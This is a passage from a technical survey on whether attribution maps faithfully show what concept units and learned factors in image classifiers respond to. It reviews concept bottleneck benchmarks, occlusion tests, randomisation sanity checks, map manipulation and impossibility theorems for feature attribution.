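where cos(w, x) measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and B is a fixed setting. The unit has no constant term. For any given image, the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the image. A chain of such layers is also a weighted sum of the original pixels. The autoencoder's encoder has no constant terms either, so this holds all the way from the pixels to the factor.

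The cost in ImageNet accuracy was less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks. To measure whether each factor responds to similar things in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score. It works as follows:

1. For each image, average the DINOv2 features of all pixels, weighted by the factor's attribution map.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of these averages for every pair of images, and take the mean, giving more weight to images with high activations.
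3. Subtract the result for a random factor with random maps, and average over all factors.

FaCT's factors scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary channels of a B-cos network. The score doesn't require human-drawn outlines, but it depends on what DINOv2 treats as similar.

Thirty-eight volunteers also rated, on a five-point scale, how interpretable a factor was based on its top ten images. They found FaCT's factors much easier to interpret than ordinary channels. Adding attribution maps raised the ratings further, by about half a point for factors in early layers and by 2.5 points for a factor that responds to upward curves. But the plotted comparison covers only factors that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Factors selected for low ratings would tend to do somewhat better on a second rating anyway, so the maps may not account for the whole gain. The ratings also don't show whether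 the meanings people found were correct.

Even when contributions sum exactly to an activation, they don't show how it would change if part of the image changed. For example, suppose a B-cos unit with w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 receives the input (3, 4). The input points in the same direction as w, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, with 1.8 from the first input and 3.2 from the second. Setting the second input to zero reduces the output to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, a drop of 3.92 instead of 3.2, because the cosine also changes. FaCT's maps show exactly how the model computed an activation on one image, but finding its response to a different image still requires running the model on that image.

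## What attribution maps have shown about concept units

Nobody knows in advance what a learned factor responds to, so it is hard to tell whether its attribution map is right. Maps for named concepts are easier to check, because a map for "yellow head" should highlight the head. Results for named concepts therefore give some idea of how far to trust maps for unnamed factors.

Attribution maps have often failed to highlight the part of the image that the concept names. If the map for "yellow head" highlights the tail, for example, the model may be predicting the concept from the tail, or it may be using the head and the attribution method may be wrong.

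### Maps that miss the named part

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues traced several CUB concepts back to the pixels. CUB divides an attribute such as wing pattern into separate yes-or-no concepts (solid, spotted, striped), so they computed one map for each and averaged them. The Integrated Gradients maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird instead of the wing. For leg colour, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. The models predicted the concepts correctly on these images, so wrong predictions cannot explain the misses.

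The evidence is a few images judged by eye. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but also suspected that existing attribution methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. If they are right about the methods, the maps are weak evidence for that conclusion.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to four CUB models. In all four, relevance spread over most of the bird, and the eyes were often among the strongest points. Different concepts could have similar maps, as "brown crown" and "pointed wings" did on a photograph of a Bewick's wren.

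Because CUB marks each body part with a point instead of an outline, they also measured the distance from the highest value on the map to that point. In images 299 pixels wide, the distance averaged about 100 pixels with LRP and about a third more with Integrated Gradients. Always guessing the centre of the image would miss a randomly placed part by about 114 pixels on average, and probably by less in practice, because photographers tend to centre their birds. The peaks of these maps may therefore have located parts no better than a fixed guess.

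Furby and colleagues suspected that different concepts had similar maps because CUB's concept labels are the same for every bird of a species. Male and female mallards, for example, share labels despite looking very different. A model can fit such labels by recognising the species from any part of the bird and then predicting all the concepts that go with it. But an attribution method that highlights whatever stands out in the image would also produce similar maps.

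Three kinds of experiment help to separate a wrong model from a wrong map:

- train the model on data where only one region can supply the evidence, and check whether the method finds that region;
- remove the region from the image and measure how much the activation changes, without using a map;
- build the model so that each activation comes from a known patch of the image, which makes an attribution method unnecessary.

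### Playing cards with a known answer

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, ran the first kind of experiment using artificial images of playing cards. Each image shows three cards, each concept is a particular card, such as the Four of Clubs, and the class is the type of poker hand. They made three datasets of 10,000 images:

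- in "random cards", any three of the 52 cards can appear together;
- in "poker cards", each type of hand is equally common, so some combinations of cards appear more often than others;
- in "class-level poker cards", each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, and only 11 different cards appear.

The models predicted the concepts with at least 99.9% accuracy on all three datasets. In the random cards dataset, the other two cards carry almost no information about whether the Four of Clubs is present, so a model this accurate must be using the Four of Clubs itself. A good attribution method should therefore highlight that card.

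With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), 70–80% of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card for most concepts in the random cards and poker cards datasets. An even spread would give about 33%, and an ordinary network trained without concept labels scored 30–40%. The good result for poker cards suggests that concepts need not be fully independent, as long as they appear in enough different combinations.

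For poker cards with class-level labels, most maps missed the correct card. The maps for the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades were correct, which makes sense because each appears in two hands, with different cards each time. The Two and Four of Hearts appear only together, in the straight flush, so the labels don't train the model to distinguish them.

All three cases used the same architecture and attribution method, and the method worked on two of them. The misses therefore probably come from what the models learned, although LRP could work on one trained network and fail on another. Swapping a single card in an image and measuring the change in each concept would show which explanation is correct.

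The experiment also shows that a wrong map can get a high score. The Five of Clubs appears only in the "pair" hand, together with the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts. Its own map scored well, but the maps for the other two cards also highlighted the Five of Clubs. The model had apparently learned to recognise the whole hand from one card. Checking whether the maps for other concepts highlight the same region guards against this mistake.

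Results on real chest X-rays were less clear. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a dataset with labels for findings such as an enlarged heart, and compared Guided Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines. The average share of positive relevance inside the outlines peaked at just under 40%, and the share of negative relevance was almost the same. The maps therefore apparently did little to separate evidence for a finding from evidence against it.

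When every image in a class was labeled with the same findings, the maps highlighted similar areas for each finding. Models trained on these class-level labels still outscored those trained on per-image labels for some findings, such as lung opacity, probably because the shared area overlapped the outline. The class-level datasets were also much smaller, with at most 44,974 images compared with 223,414, so the labels were not the only difference.

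### Scoring maps against outlines

*CBM-Bench*, the 2026 benchmark by Alshami and colleagues, applies a similar measure to six models and three datasets. The energy pointing score is the share of a map's positive values that falls inside the outlined region:

EPG = Σ M × A⁺ / Σ A⁺

Here A⁺ is the attribution map with negative values set to zero, M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and the sums run over all pixels. If the positive values add up to 10 and those on the head add up to 4, the score for "yellow head" is 0.4.

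Scores for different parts are hard to compare without the size of each region, because an even map, which highlights every pixel equally, gets a score equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. If the head covers 5% of the photograph, a score of 0.4 would be eight times the even map's score. If a car body covers 32% of the image, 0.4 would be only 1.25 times the even map's score.

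All six models use a ResNet-50 as their image network. The basic CBM has one value per concept, and CEM has 16. MCBM adds noise to the concept values during training. AR-CBM predicts yes-or-no concepts one after another, and the two versions of SCBM model how concepts vary together. The even-map scores in the table are approximate because they are averages of the region sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for the training images.

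| Dataset | Even map | Method | CBM | MCBM | CEM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G | AR-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.12 | Grad-CAM | 0.280 | 0.260 | 0.403 | 0.371 | 0.344 | 0.376 |
| CUB | 0.12 | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.652 | 0.525 | 0.676 | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.646 |
| CUB | 0.12 | Input × gradient | 0.219 | 0.293 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.271 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.174 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.164 |
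| PartImageNet | 0.07 | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.220 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.230 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | Input × gradient | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.123 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | Grad-CAM | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.074 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | Input × gradient | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.056 |

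On Pascal-Part, the input × gradient maps were no better than a uniform map, and Grad-CAM was only slightly better, even though five of the six models predicted concepts with at least 95% accuracy on every dataset. Accurate predictions therefore do not guarantee well-placed maps. The scores on CUB look much higher, but the only regions that *CBM-Bench* lists for CUB are outlines of the whole bird. If the scores use those outlines, they measure whether a map highlights the bird rather than the background, so a map for "yellow head" could get a perfect score by highlighting the tail.

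The attribution method affects the score more than the model does. On CUB, the basic CBM scores 0.280 with Grad-CAM, 0.652 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.219 with input × gradient. With Grad-CAM, scores for different models range only from 0.260 to 0.403.

The methods also disagree about which models are best. On CUB, MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but ties for first with input × gradient. Alshami and colleagues measured the agreement between these rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

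| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and input × gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only one does. That correlation, between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, is not very surprising, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map.

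Alshami and colleagues argue that weak localization is not an artefact of one attribution method, because concepts with high accuracy often score poorly with all three. The argument is fair, but all three methods could have trouble with small parts. For example, the last layer of a ResNet-50 normally gives a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. The average left eye in Pascal-Part covers 0.35%. Even if Grad-CAM highlighted only the cell containing the eye, the score could not exceed about 0.17. More than half of the 89 parts in Pascal-Part are smaller on average than one cell, so a low score for one of them is weak evidence about what the model uses.

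### Covering the part instead of mapping it

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) studied locality without attribution maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They call a concept local if a limited region of the image is enough to predict it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not affect its prediction.

One study's most direct test covers either a concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region with black, then compares the average change in the predicted concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, the covered region is a circle around the part's marked point, excluding any pixels closer to another part. The test also uses COCO, where the concepts are objects such as bowls, and artificial images in which each position contains either a square or a triangle. The models tested include ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability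 distribution.

| Dataset | Model | Own region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Artificial shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

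On CUB, covering a bird's tail affected the predicted tail colour barely more than covering another part did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer the tail's colour from the head or body. Because this test used no attribution method, it supports the view that the misplaced maps on CUB are due to the models rather than the attribution methods.

The artificial shapes show why the two columns need careful comparison. The shapes are independent of one another, and CEM reached 100% accuracy, so it almost certainly used the correct positions. Yet covering an unrelated position changed its predictions nearly as much as covering the correct one, probably because the model had never seen a black patch in training and the patch itself disrupted it. On CUB, the small size of both effects is more informative, because it means the model can make nearly the same prediction without the named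 part. The model might still normally use that part along with other evidence that is sufficient by itself, as with the two wings in the earlier occlusion example.

A second test alters pixels outside the region to find the largest change in the prediction. On the artificial shapes, this worst-case change was at least 0.4 for every model and above 0.9 for CBMs with seven layers. Depth still made the problem worse when the researchers held constant either the number of parameters or the area visible to each unit. But the search can set the outside pixels to any values, including patterns that never occur in real images. The seven-layer CBM had the maximum worst-case change of 1.0, although covering an unrelated shape changed its predictions by only 0.052. The search shows that outside pixels can affect a concept, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

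Raman and colleagues also varied how many combinations of concepts the model saw in training. For each concept, they measured the largest difference in predicted value between two images with the same label for that concept. This difference shrank with more combinations on the artificial shapes, CUB and COCO. That fits the playing-card result, but removing combinations also removed training images, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

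### Models that reveal which patch they used

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined CUB's labels and then built a model whose evidence they could locate exactly. The original per-image labels agree with the majority-vote species labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw the attribute in the photograph but the species label marks it as absent.

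A model that matched what the annotators saw in every photograph would therefore get about 82% on the species labels. The CBM and CEM in the audit got about 95%. To score that high, a model has to predict what is typical of the species even when the photograph shows something else. The 82% is not a strict limit, since only one person annotated each photograph and some of the disagreements are mistakes, but near-perfect concept accuracy on CUB should still raise suspicion.

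The audit's local model scores every 33 × 33-pixel patch for each concept and uses the highest score as the concept score, so the location of the evidence is known without an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same model once with species labels and once with per-image labels. They counted how often the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the correct body part in images 224 pixels wide, including only images where the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the concept.

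| Part | Species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A randomly chosen point would be close enough about 7% of the time. With species labels, the model usually relied on the head for head concepts, but it also did so for many body, wing and tail concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels. Per-image labels made the locations more balanced, though the results for tails and legs were still close to chance.

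This is strong evidence that labels can cause a model to use the wrong region, and it shows that local features are not enough to prevent the problem. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared parts that can share a description, such as a white breast and a white belly, and checked whether the winning patch was closer to the correct one. The model was right 52% of the time with species labels and 57% with per-image labels, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

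Most CBMs use larger regions of the image, so the results for the local model may not apply to them. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also blurred the part each concept names and compared the local model with CEM, both trained on species labels. In the local model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the part lowered the score by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. The drop was 0.755 for concepts on the head and 0.135 for concepts elsewhere, which fits the locations of the winning patches.

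In CEM, blurring the named part lowered the concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, or 0.017 more than blurring a random area. But blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the part affected the classification but had little effect on the concept named after it. An attribution map for such a concept that misses the part may well be an accurate account of how the model computes the concept.

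### Training the evidence into the right region

A model can also be trained on where the evidence for a concept should be. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced EA-CBM, which computes a spatial map for each concept and averages it to get the concept's value. Training uses outlines of the named parts in three ways. One loss matches the image features inside an outline to the correct concept. Another rewards positive map values inside the outline and penalises them outside. The third use involves altered images, and trains the model so that removing the named part lowers the concept value more than removing a control region of similar size. After training, the model needs only the image.

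Yan and colleagues score localization by centring a 90 × 90-pixel window on the highest point of a Grad-CAM map and counting a hit if the window touches the annotated region. This test is lenient because the window covers about 16% of a 224 × 224-pixel image, so a random peak would hit a typical point-sized part about 16% of the time. They acknowledge that a peak outside the part can count as a hit.

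On CUB, EA-CBM scored 98.4% on localization with the three region losses and 17.8% without them, which is close to chance for a randomly placed point. Classification accuracy was nearly identical, at 85.9% and 86.2% respectively. Across all six datasets with annotated regions, removing the losses reduced localization by 35 to 81 percentage points, while accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. The architecture and attribution method stayed the same, so Grad-CAM can produce well-placed maps for this kind of model, but classification accuracy does not indicate which version produces them.

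However, a model trained to produce a well-placed map may not use the pixels under it. EA-CBM uses a vision transformer, whose positions exchange information, so the value at one position can depend on pixels elsewhere. Yan and colleagues therefore removed the named parts from test images, using a different procedure from the one in training. They measured the drop in each concept's value in standard deviations of that value across the test set. The average drop ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 across datasets, compared with at most 0.21 when they removed a control region.

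The third loss strongly affected the results of this test. Without it, removing the named part caused an average drop of only 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations. But the localization scores barely moved, changing by at most 1.1 points on any dataset and from 98.4% to 98.2% on CUB. So two models can have equally well-placed maps and still differ in how much they depend on the highlighted part, and measuring that difference requires changing the image.

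With outlines on only 5% of the training images, localization was 29 to 65 points higher than without the region losses. But learned factors have no correct region to outline, so they can't be trained this way. The removal test can still be used on them because it doesn't require a factor to have a name. One can remove the region that a factor's map highlights, remove several regions of similar size elsewhere in the same image, and compare the drops in activation.

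## Reliability tests and theorems for attribution maps

An attribution map can fall on the right part of an image and still have little to do with the trained model. For example, an edge detector outlines a bird quite well without using a model. Researchers have therefore devised tests that do not depend on human-drawn outlines, and have proved limits on what some maps can reveal. Most of this work concerns class scores, but the tests apply to learned factors with only small changes.

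### Randomising the weights

If a map explains a trained network, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. The first resets the weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which can memorise its training images but cannot learn any real connection between images and labels.

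Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, did the same. It also had the highest localization scores in *CBM-Bench*. If those scores on CUB measure overlap with the whole bird, a method that traces the bird's edges could score well with almost any network.

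For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison used signed or absolute values. After several blocks of the network were randomized, the outline of a bird remained visible and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. But the correlation between signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Multiplying gradients by pixel values preserves some of the image's structure in the map, even when the gradients are random. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.1. Trained gradients of 2 and −1 give scores of 1.8 and −0.1, while random gradients of −1 and 3 give −0.9 and 0.3. The first pixel has the larger absolute score both times, although both signs have flipped.

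### When the randomisation test misleads

The choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check that compares maps from a trained network and a random one. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the rest of the picture is blank, so a good map highlights the digit for the trained network, and the random network also responds mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that similar maps on such images are no evidence against the method.

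Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. The guided backpropagation map covered both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so the method passed. The evidence consists of example images, so it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model but not how reliably it does. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

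Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that blurring the regions ranked highest by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the class score more than blurring those ranked highest by plain gradients, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. The paper gives two reasons why the two tests disagree.

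One is that noise does well on the randomisation test. A common measure of similarity between maps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero. With variances of 0.05 and C = 0.001, the factor is about 0.01, which the test counts as an excellent result. A method that produced nothing but random speckle would beat any real explanation.

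The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the randomised part. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on that surface for any g, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations in φ also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a single unit with random weights. If φ produces equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and every strong one is at least ten times as large as any weak one, the theorem implies that the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong ones.

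Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the originals. The attribution map barely changed, which was correct because the output had barely changed either. They recommend treating the randomisation test as pass or fail instead of using it to rank methods. They also suggest randomising from the input end upwards might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations.

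Recent papers mostly give the test this smaller role. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists a 2024 variant that averages the results over noisy copies of each image for greater stability.

The newer results also show why a similarity score needs a reference value. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares its masks before and after full randomisation of the model's weights on 100 ImageNet images and reports an intersection over union of 0.042. Two unrelated masks that each cover 8% of an image would score about the same. The result therefore rules out masks that don't depend on the weights, but it doesn't show that the masks are correct.

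*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) is closer to the case of a learned factor because it explains the distance between two embeddings instead of a class score. When layers were randomised cumulatively, the correlation with the original map never exceeded 0.30, but when only the fourth layer was randomised, it was 0.92. Either the method is insensitive to that layer or the layer hardly affects the distance. Measuring how much the distance itself changed would show which explanation is right.

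*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a second test, which checks whether the map changes when the image's pixels are shuffled. An edge detector would easily pass, so this test cannot replace the one on weights.

### Testing the map of one factor

A factor's activation does not depend on the head, so the layers to randomise are the ones between the pixels and the factor. The replies above suggest the following procedure:

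1. Choose a few dozen images on which the factor is active, preferably with several objects in each.
2. Randomise the encoder from the input end upwards, and check at each stage that the factor's value has changed.
3. Attribute the value before the final ReLU. A random encoder often leaves the factor inactive, and the resulting blank map would look like a pass.
4. Repeat with about ten random seeds and compare the signed maps using rank correlation.
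5. For reference, add slight noise to each image and compare the trained encoder's maps with and without it.

Suppose a trained encoder's maps with noise correlate at 0.8 with its maps without noise. If its maps also correlate at about 0.8 with maps from random encoders, they do not depend on what the encoder learned, and one should discard them. If both correlations are near zero, the maps are mostly noise and no more useful.

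A second control keeps the trained encoder and replaces only the factor. Many models compute a factor by multiplying the feature vector by a weight vector, so one can replace the weight vector with random vectors of the same length and compute their maps. Maps for random directions usually partly resemble each other, because strong features influence all of them. These maps are best compared by absolute value, since a direction and its opposite give maps with opposite signs.

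If maps for 20 random directions correlate at 0.7 with one another, and the factor's map correlates at 0.7 with them, the map shows what the encoder responds to in general. It is then not useful evidence about this factor, even if it passed the test on weights. If the factor's map correlated with the random maps at only 0.2, it would be specific to the factor, though it could still be wrong.

### Shifting the pixel values

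Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, subtracted 1 from every pixel of a network's input images, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks give the same output for every image, so a reliable attribution method should give the same map for both.

The toy factor from earlier, c = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how a method can fail. At (1, 1) the activation is 1, and gradient × input gives each input a score of 1. After the shift, the same bird has inputs (0, 0) and the factor is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1). The activation and both gradients are still 1, but both scores are now 0.

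On handwritten digits, plain gradients and guided backpropagation were unaffected, while gradient × input and a version of LRP gave different maps. Integrated Gradients maps stayed the same with a black image as the baseline but changed with a baseline of all zeros. Kindermans and colleagues then added a fixed checkerboard to every image and compensated for it in the first layer. The checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with either baseline.

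Converting the baseline along with the input leaves the Integrated Gradients scores unchanged, as in the earlier temperature example. The method fails only when someone defines the baseline as a number, such as zero, instead of as a particular picture. This defence does not apply to gradient × input because its implicit baseline is always zero.

The test is easy to run on a single factor. The user shifts the pixels, adjusts the first-layer biases to compensate, and confirms that the factor's activation is unchanged. If a convolutional network pads its images with zeros, the padding must be shifted too. The maps from before and after the shift should then agree apart from rounding errors, so the test needs no statistics or repeated seeds. If they differ, the map should be discarded or recomputed with a baseline that moves with the image. Guided backpropagation passes this test but does poorly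 on the random-weights test, so the tests on weights and random directions are still needed.

### Small changes and deliberate manipulation

Noise too faint to notice can also alter an attribution map. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs, randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 units on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the predicted class did not change.

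Perturbations designed to change the map altered it much more. In a photograph of a truck, one such perturbation moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the whole map in advance. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

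‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h gives the attribution map, g gives the network's outputs, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. It worked for all six methods they tried, including LRP and Integrated Gradients. In one case, the map spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated, while the photograph looked unchanged.

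Ghorbani and colleagues stress that these results don't imply an error in the attribution method. The network's sensitivity can really differ between two nearly identical images, as the toy factor's did on either side of its threshold. The random noise they added also left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so the low overlap is a bigger problem for claims about individual pixels than for claims about regions.

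Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound on how far a normalised gradient map can change between two images with the same output. Images with that output form a surface, and the bound is the distance between the two images along this surface times its greatest curvature. A ReLU has a sharp corner, where the curvature has no limit, so they replace each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), before computing maps. Softplus rounds off the corner more as β gets smaller. A β of about 1 undid most of the manipulation. SmoothGrad helped about as much but needed far more computation. However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions.

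Manipulation is mainly a danger when someone else supplies the images. For ordinary photographs, it is enough to add faint noise to an image ten or more times, keep the copies on which the factor's activation stays within about 5% of its original value, and average each map over patches the size of a small body part. If the highlighted patch moves, for example from a bird's wing to the reeds, the map for that image should be discarded. If only individual pixels change, the highlighted region is still usable, but the finer detail should be ignored.

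### What a complete and linear map cannot reveal

People often read a high score on the wing as a prediction that changing the wing would change the activation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others.

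The theorem also assumes that the input can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside that interval, as a black image usually does. Its second assumption is that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

A small example shows the difficulty. Three factors respond only to how yellow a bird's head is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0, and the head of the bird in the photograph is at 0.5.

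| Factor | Response as yellowness rises from 0 | Activation at 0.5 | Score | Activation at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises steadily | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | rises to 1.2 at 0.3, then falls | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | rises to 1.0 at 0.25, then stays level | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Completeness requires a score of 1.0 for all three, since each activation rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the photograph. But making the head slightly yellower raises A, lowers B and leaves C unchanged.

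Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. For any behaviour near the image and any score, some model in the class has both. Now suppose a user has to decide from the map whether an activation rises or falls. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of answering "rises" when it does rise, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of answering "falls" when it does fall. The theorem states that

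specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule for reading the map is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the activation depends on the input at all. Plain gradients can answer such questions for small enough changes, but that guarantee does not cover larger ones, such as replacing a whole wing.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, and training might produce easier ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images. The image tests may underestimate how useful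 a map is in practice, because they changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually draw conclusions about regions.

Running the model on altered inputs avoids the theorem. Suppose the output can change by at most L times the change in an input, and the question is whether it changes by more than ε when that input moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

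1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 trials give a 90% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels.

Answering a specific question about a factor takes much less computation. The earlier test of painting out the reeds needs only one extra run per photograph, and its result is stronger evidence than the map. However, it is hard to replace the reeds without changing anything else.

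*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. No ranking of features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If one good model relies more on reeds and another relies more on white wing patches, a single ranking cannot match both. So if an encoder retrained with a new seed gives a different map, the map may be correctly showing that the new encoder uses different evidence. This does not apply to the seeds in the randomisation test, which only produce random encoders for comparison.

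### Signals that nobody suspects

Someone studying a learned factor usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help then. They trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on hand X-rays, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They classed a model as flawed if adding the signal moved more than 85% of images into the wrong class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

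For the tag on hand X-rays, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave these similarities, measured by SSIM:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Flawed model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 |
| Flawed and normal models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35–0.39 |

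The first row shows that maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal. The second is more worrying, because the maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. The third row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of ordinary images do not reveal the flaw, yet by their own rule of thumb these values mean the maps looked quite different. But a difference would not lead anyone to look for a tag that is missing from the image, and noise alone can lower SSIM. None of the methods reliably showed that the model used the blurred background, even when the researchers knew that it did.

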